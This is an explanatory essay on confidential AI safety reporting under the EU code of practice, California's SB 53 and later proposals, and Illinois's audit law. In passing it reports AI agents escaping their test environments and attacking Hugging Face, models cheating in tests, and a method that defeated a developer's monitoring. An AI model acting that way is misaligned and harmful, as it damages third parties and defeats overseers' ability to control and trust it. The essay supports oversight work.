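California's attorney general had to open an investigation to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Some laws instead require developers to routinely send confidential safety reports to officials or auditors. The European Union asks for the most complete of these reports.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice promises the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code's text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, asks for much more than most system cards contain:

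| Subject | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| The model | Its architecture, training method and data, its system prompt, and how the company uses it, including to build or oversee other models |
| The decision to proceed | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |
| Tests | All relevant results, how testers drew out the model's abilities, human baselines where they apply, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
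| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, and the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outside review | Available reports from external evaluators, or a reason for not using any |
| The next six months | How the company plans to develop the model further, and how its successors may differ |

The random samples are especially useful, because a developer that picks its own examples can pick flattering ones. Five is a small number, though. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, the chance that five samples include at least one cheating run is:

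1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 50 samples the chance is above 99%. The code lets the AI Office ask for a larger sample, so an official who suspects cheating can get one.

A report like this could have shown whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which was the main factual question about the model. The AI Office was entitled to the test results and reasoning that OpenAI's system card left out.

The code also gives outside evaluators better terms than METR had in its early reviews of Anthropic's reports, when Anthropic could veto the reviews. After releasing a model, developers must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to it, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

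### When the report arrives and what the public sees

Developers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows redactions only where national security law requires them. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, which is nearly as long as the public waited for Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer must still supply an interim version without delay, and that version must at least explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable.

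None of this gives the office time to read the report before the release. A developer can submit hundreds of pages in the morning and launch the model that afternoon, so the report is more useful for questioning a release afterwards than for preventing one.

Developers must also update the report when something seriously undermines their case for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or a near miss. They must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it.

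A developer must write a Model Report only for a model it puts on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it would not have had to send the AI Office a report on it. It would still have had to report a serious incident, because that duty covers a model's whole lifecycle. Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its model to the break-in on 20 July, so if the break-in counted as serious, its first report was due by 25 July. California's law reportedly didn't require OpenAI to report the incident.

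The public is entitled to see much less than the AI Office. Signatories promise to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary", and Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. A reader who finds a summary vague therefore can't tell whether the full report is more specific.

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

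The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, of which the AI Office is part, could not enforce them until a year later. It can now require documents from a developer and, if what it receives is insufficient, evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A company that signs the code is still subject to these powers, since Samwald and his co-authors state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

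The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Companies can also be fined for giving misleading answers to the Commission's questions, with the same maximum according to a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The Commission has shown it is willing to fine large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

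The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so he probably saw the letters. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published a summary of that data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

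Although the letters are titled "Simple request for information", requests to developers of general-purpose AI *models* fall under Article 91, which lets the Commission require the information and obliges it to set a deadline and warn of fines. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI *system*, meaning a product built on a model, but can be fined for a misleading reply.

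After OpenAI and Anthropic replied, the Commission sent them more specific questions on 6 November about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

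Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the Commission needed to ask again because her officials lacked an overall picture. Both companies had reported incidents, she said, but her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic's experience supports her, since the company didn't discover a break-in from January until August. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't cover incidents the company hasn't noticed.

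By early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company or a fine under these rules. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Virkkunen described information requests as the normal first step. But the replies are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they satisfied the AI Office or it is still reviewing them.

### Enough people to read the reports

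A regulator with strong powers can still lack the staff to use them, as the FDA did with food labels. There is little public evidence of how many people at the AI Office can examine a Model Report closely. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many it would need. Suppose ten developers each submit four new or updated reports a year, and each report occupies four specialists for six weeks:

10 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 960 weeks of work

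If specialists spent six weeks on each report and worked 44 weeks a year, the reports would occupy about 22 of them full time. They would have no time for incident reports, the replies of more than 30 companies, or testing models themselves. At one week per report, four people would be enough, but they would mostly be checking whether the developer had filled in every section.

A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office, Arab48 reports, and Mätzler mentions a new lead scientific adviser for testing models. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter more than extra people to read the reports, because an employee may know what a report leaves out. In September, more than a month after its powers took effect, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

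Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The groups want strict enforcement and may emphasise whatever supports it, but the Commission's decision to build its own test environments suggests that it agrees with them on this point.

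### Confidential summaries in California

SB 53 covers part of what the EU's Model Reports miss. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, including models they never release to customers. Because the developer writes the summary, the Californian office would have to notice that something was missing and ask for it, whereas the EU's AI Office can start from the test results.

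The California Legislature exempted these summaries, incident reports and reports from employees from the state's public records law. There are good reasons for each exemption. An employee who reports a danger may fear retaliation, and a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. But a journalist who suspects the office has ignored a warning can't request the document that would prove it.

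The people who know enough to read such documents often move between governments and developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, and one contributor, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and their adviser Dean Ball has moved to OpenAI. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and the state needs people like Chen. But an official who may later want a job at a developer has a reason to avoid antagonizing it, and the public can't check the documents for signs of leniency because it never sees them.

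### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois has chosen a different reader. From 2028 its SB 315 requires yearly independent audits, with redacted versions of the audit reports published.

| Rule | Who reads the full information | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The AI Office | The developer's summary, "as necessary" |
| SB 53, risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, which gets only a summary | No right to the summary |
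| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | An independent auditor | A redacted audit report |

Of the three designs, only Illinois's gives the public an outsider's judgement of the company. Even a heavily redacted audit can show whether the auditor got the records it asked for and whether the company passed. California's SB 53 also originally required independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition to the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

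California has since started to regulate auditors without requiring audits. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) and creates a second category, the "independent verification organisation", which can test models for safety. The state must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to implement both laws faster.

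Registration can exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, such as shares in the company it audits, but auditors would still need access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR takes no payment from developers for this work, so banning fees would not remove the pressure.

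The pool of auditors is also small. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR already has staff inside Anthropic, and Apollo has tested models for Google. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. That makes the work closer to technical help than to an audit, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

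### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November Newsom released proposals that would go much further than SB 53. The state would set baseline safety standards, whereas SB 53 leaves each company to write its own, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need independent testing of their models during training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and order a dangerous model shut down.

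Auditors would need a state licence, which they could lose if they lacked independence or expertise. They would give the state their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals also ask the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, and this may be the most important idea for independence. Suppose there are five licensed auditors, and only two are strict enough to find a particular fault. A company that knows which two they are will hire one of the other three, and the fault will stay hidden every year. If the state picks at random, the chance of finding it is 40% in the first year. Over three yearly audits, with a new draw each time, the chance that at least one finds it is:

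1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

A lenient auditor would also have less reason to be lenient, since it couldn't win more work that way.

Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on a closely related question, so a state regulator might learn things that the public still couldn't.

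A shutdown order would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. It would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. This is a real sanction, but it works only if the state learns of the danger in time. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the attack had ended, so a report within 48 hours of that discovery would have come too late to prevent the damage. Continuous testing by someone with access to the company's systems would have had a better chance of catching the attack.

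The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and Cuéllar said Anthropic was encouraged by the report. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and most of its proposed maximum penalty in the legislature, so a new bill may also be weaker than the recommendations.

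### What confidentiality gains and loses

Much of the best evidence about AI risks is dangerous to publish or could expose the developer to lawsuits. A developer can show a regulator the questions in a biological weapons test, or the method that defeated its monitoring system, without revealing them to attackers. It also has less reason to be vague, because confidential admissions are less likely to end up in a lawsuit the way OpenAI's public ones did, though a court or another agency may still obtain the documents. The EU code offers some further reassurance by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

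A regulator can also insist on an answer, whereas Google's critics and METR depended on what the companies agreed to share.

The greatest drawback of confidential reporting is that nobody can easily check the regulator. In New York, the State Comptroller's staff found many potential violations that the city's consumer protection department had missed when it reviewed companies' published hiring audits. The department used lists made by researchers and campaigners, who could not have made those lists if the audits had been confidential. Only officials with a right to see the documents could then have repeated the review.

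Confidentiality can weaken the regulator too. Virkkunen's officials found out about some incidents from newspapers, even though developers had a legal duty to report serious ones to the AI Office. Journalists, victims and independent researchers notice things that a regulator misses, without being paid by it. If developers published less because they were sending more to regulators in Brussels or Sacramento, officials would lose some of their best sources.

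### A full report for the regulator and a summary for everyone else

One compromise, which the EU code partly adopts, is to require a full report to the authority and a shorter public version without the dangerous details. The weakness is that the public version can be too vague. A developer could tell the AI Office that a model cheated in a third of its tests and tell the public that it "showed some limitations in evaluation settings". Both statements would be true, but only the AI Office would know how much the public one left out.

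Someone who has read the full report therefore needs to vouch for the summary, as METR did for Anthropic's redactions in 2025. The AI Office could state in one sentence that the summary omits nothing that would change a reader's view of the risk. It would then share the blame if the summary proved misleading, so it would have a reason to read carefully.

The public also needs a way to judge how closely the regulator examines reports. Suppose a developer would save €100 million by leaving a bad result out of its Model Report, and would be fined €600 million if the AI Office found out. Leaving the result out would save money on average if the chance of discovery were below one in six. The developer can estimate that chance from the number and quality of the questions it receives, but the public has no such information. The office could publish the date each report arrived, how many rounds of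 questions it asked, and whether it tested the model itself. These facts would reveal no trade secrets and would be of little use to an attacker. A legislator could then see, for example, if the office had accepted 40 reports in a year without asking about any of them.

Counts can't show whether the questions were good. To judge that, somebody outside the agency has to read a sample of the confidential files. An audit office or a parliamentary committee with the right clearance could do this, but it would need its own technical experts who neither work for the developers nor hope to.
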